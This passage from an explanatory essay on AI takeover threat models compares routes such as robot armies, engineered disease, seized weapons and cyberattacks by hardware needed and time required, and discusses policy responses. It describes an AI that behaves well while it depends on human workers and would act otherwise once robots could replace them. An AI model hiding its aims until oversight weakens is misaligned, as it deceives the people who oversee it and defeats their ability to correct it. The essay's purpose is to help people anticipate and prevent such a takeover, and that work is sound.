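| An AI that can survive without people | Robots, mines, power stations, chip factories | Years, perhaps decades |
| A newly built robot army | Robots and the factories to make them | Probably a year or more |
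| An engineered disease | Little beyond a laboratory | Time to grow and test it |
| An AI that rules through human workers | Little beyond phones or earpieces | Very little |
| An AI that seizes existing weapons | Little or none | Very little |
| A cyberattack on banks or power grids | Little or none | Very little |

Other obstacles may still prevent the threats that need little hardware. Weapons have locks and codes, soldiers can refuse orders, and banks employ security staff. But these defences need people to maintain them, unlike physical limits such as the time concrete takes to harden.

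An AI's dependence on people also does not protect against human attackers. A terrorist group that wanted to kill as many people as possible might not care whether the power stations kept running afterwards.

### Why a slow start gives little comfort

Even threats that need new factories could arrive quickly after a slow start. Suppose the number of robots first doubles in two years, and each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. The table shows how long people would have before there were about 1,000 times as many robots as at the start, depending on when they began to respond.

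| Robots when the response begins | Years left if growth accelerates | Years left if every doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the starting number | 6.9 | 18 |
| 8 times | 4.0 | 14 |
| 32 times | 2.2 | 10 |
| 128 times | 1.0 | 6 |

A government that waited for a 32-fold increase would already have used three quarters of the time available. If it then needed three years to pass a law and set up inspections, it would finish too late. With steady growth, it would have seven years to spare.

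Mines, power lines or construction could eventually hold growth back, but they may still allow a dangerous amount of it first. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly argues that even if regulation or customers' preferences kept many tasks in human hands, economic output could rise enormously before those tasks held it back. It rates explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything.

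People might also come to trust AI too much during the slow years. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to cooperate with them whatever its aims, so its good behaviour in that period would be weak evidence of how it would behave once robots could replace those workers.

### Whether people would use the time

Cybersecurity is a discouraging example of how people use a delay. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames the growing danger on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated "for far too long". Organisations had years to fix these weaknesses before AI made them so easy to find.

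Even specialists can be slow to see a change. According to Martin, when Horne spoke on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may not measure the same thing, but they suggest a lag of weeks or months at an agency whose job is to watch for attacks. AI is also helping defenders, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month.

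Governments may also have reasons not to act. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a scenario in which countries agree to limit automation, but any country that cheats can win markets from those that comply. The agreements fail, and most people don't object, because automation at first makes their lives better.

Physical limits could make such agreements easier to keep. Inspectors can count robot factories and measure their electricity use more easily than they can check what an AI is computing. A country that cheated would also need time to build enough robots to gain much, so others could respond before they fell far behind.

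Waiting can be harmful, however, if people come to depend on AI in the meantime. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to provide essential services without it. A hospital that stopped training its own pharmacists could switch off its AI only if it was willing to stop dispensing medicines. People have learned to manage dangerous technology before, by building the institutions that made aviation and nuclear energy safer, but they may not learn quickly enough this time.

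Cotra suggests using the time to map everything that keeps AI running and track how many people that still takes. If the number fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, governments would have warning that one of the main physical obstacles to an AI takeover was disappearing. They could also slow the fall by requiring some power stations and chip factories to be run by people.
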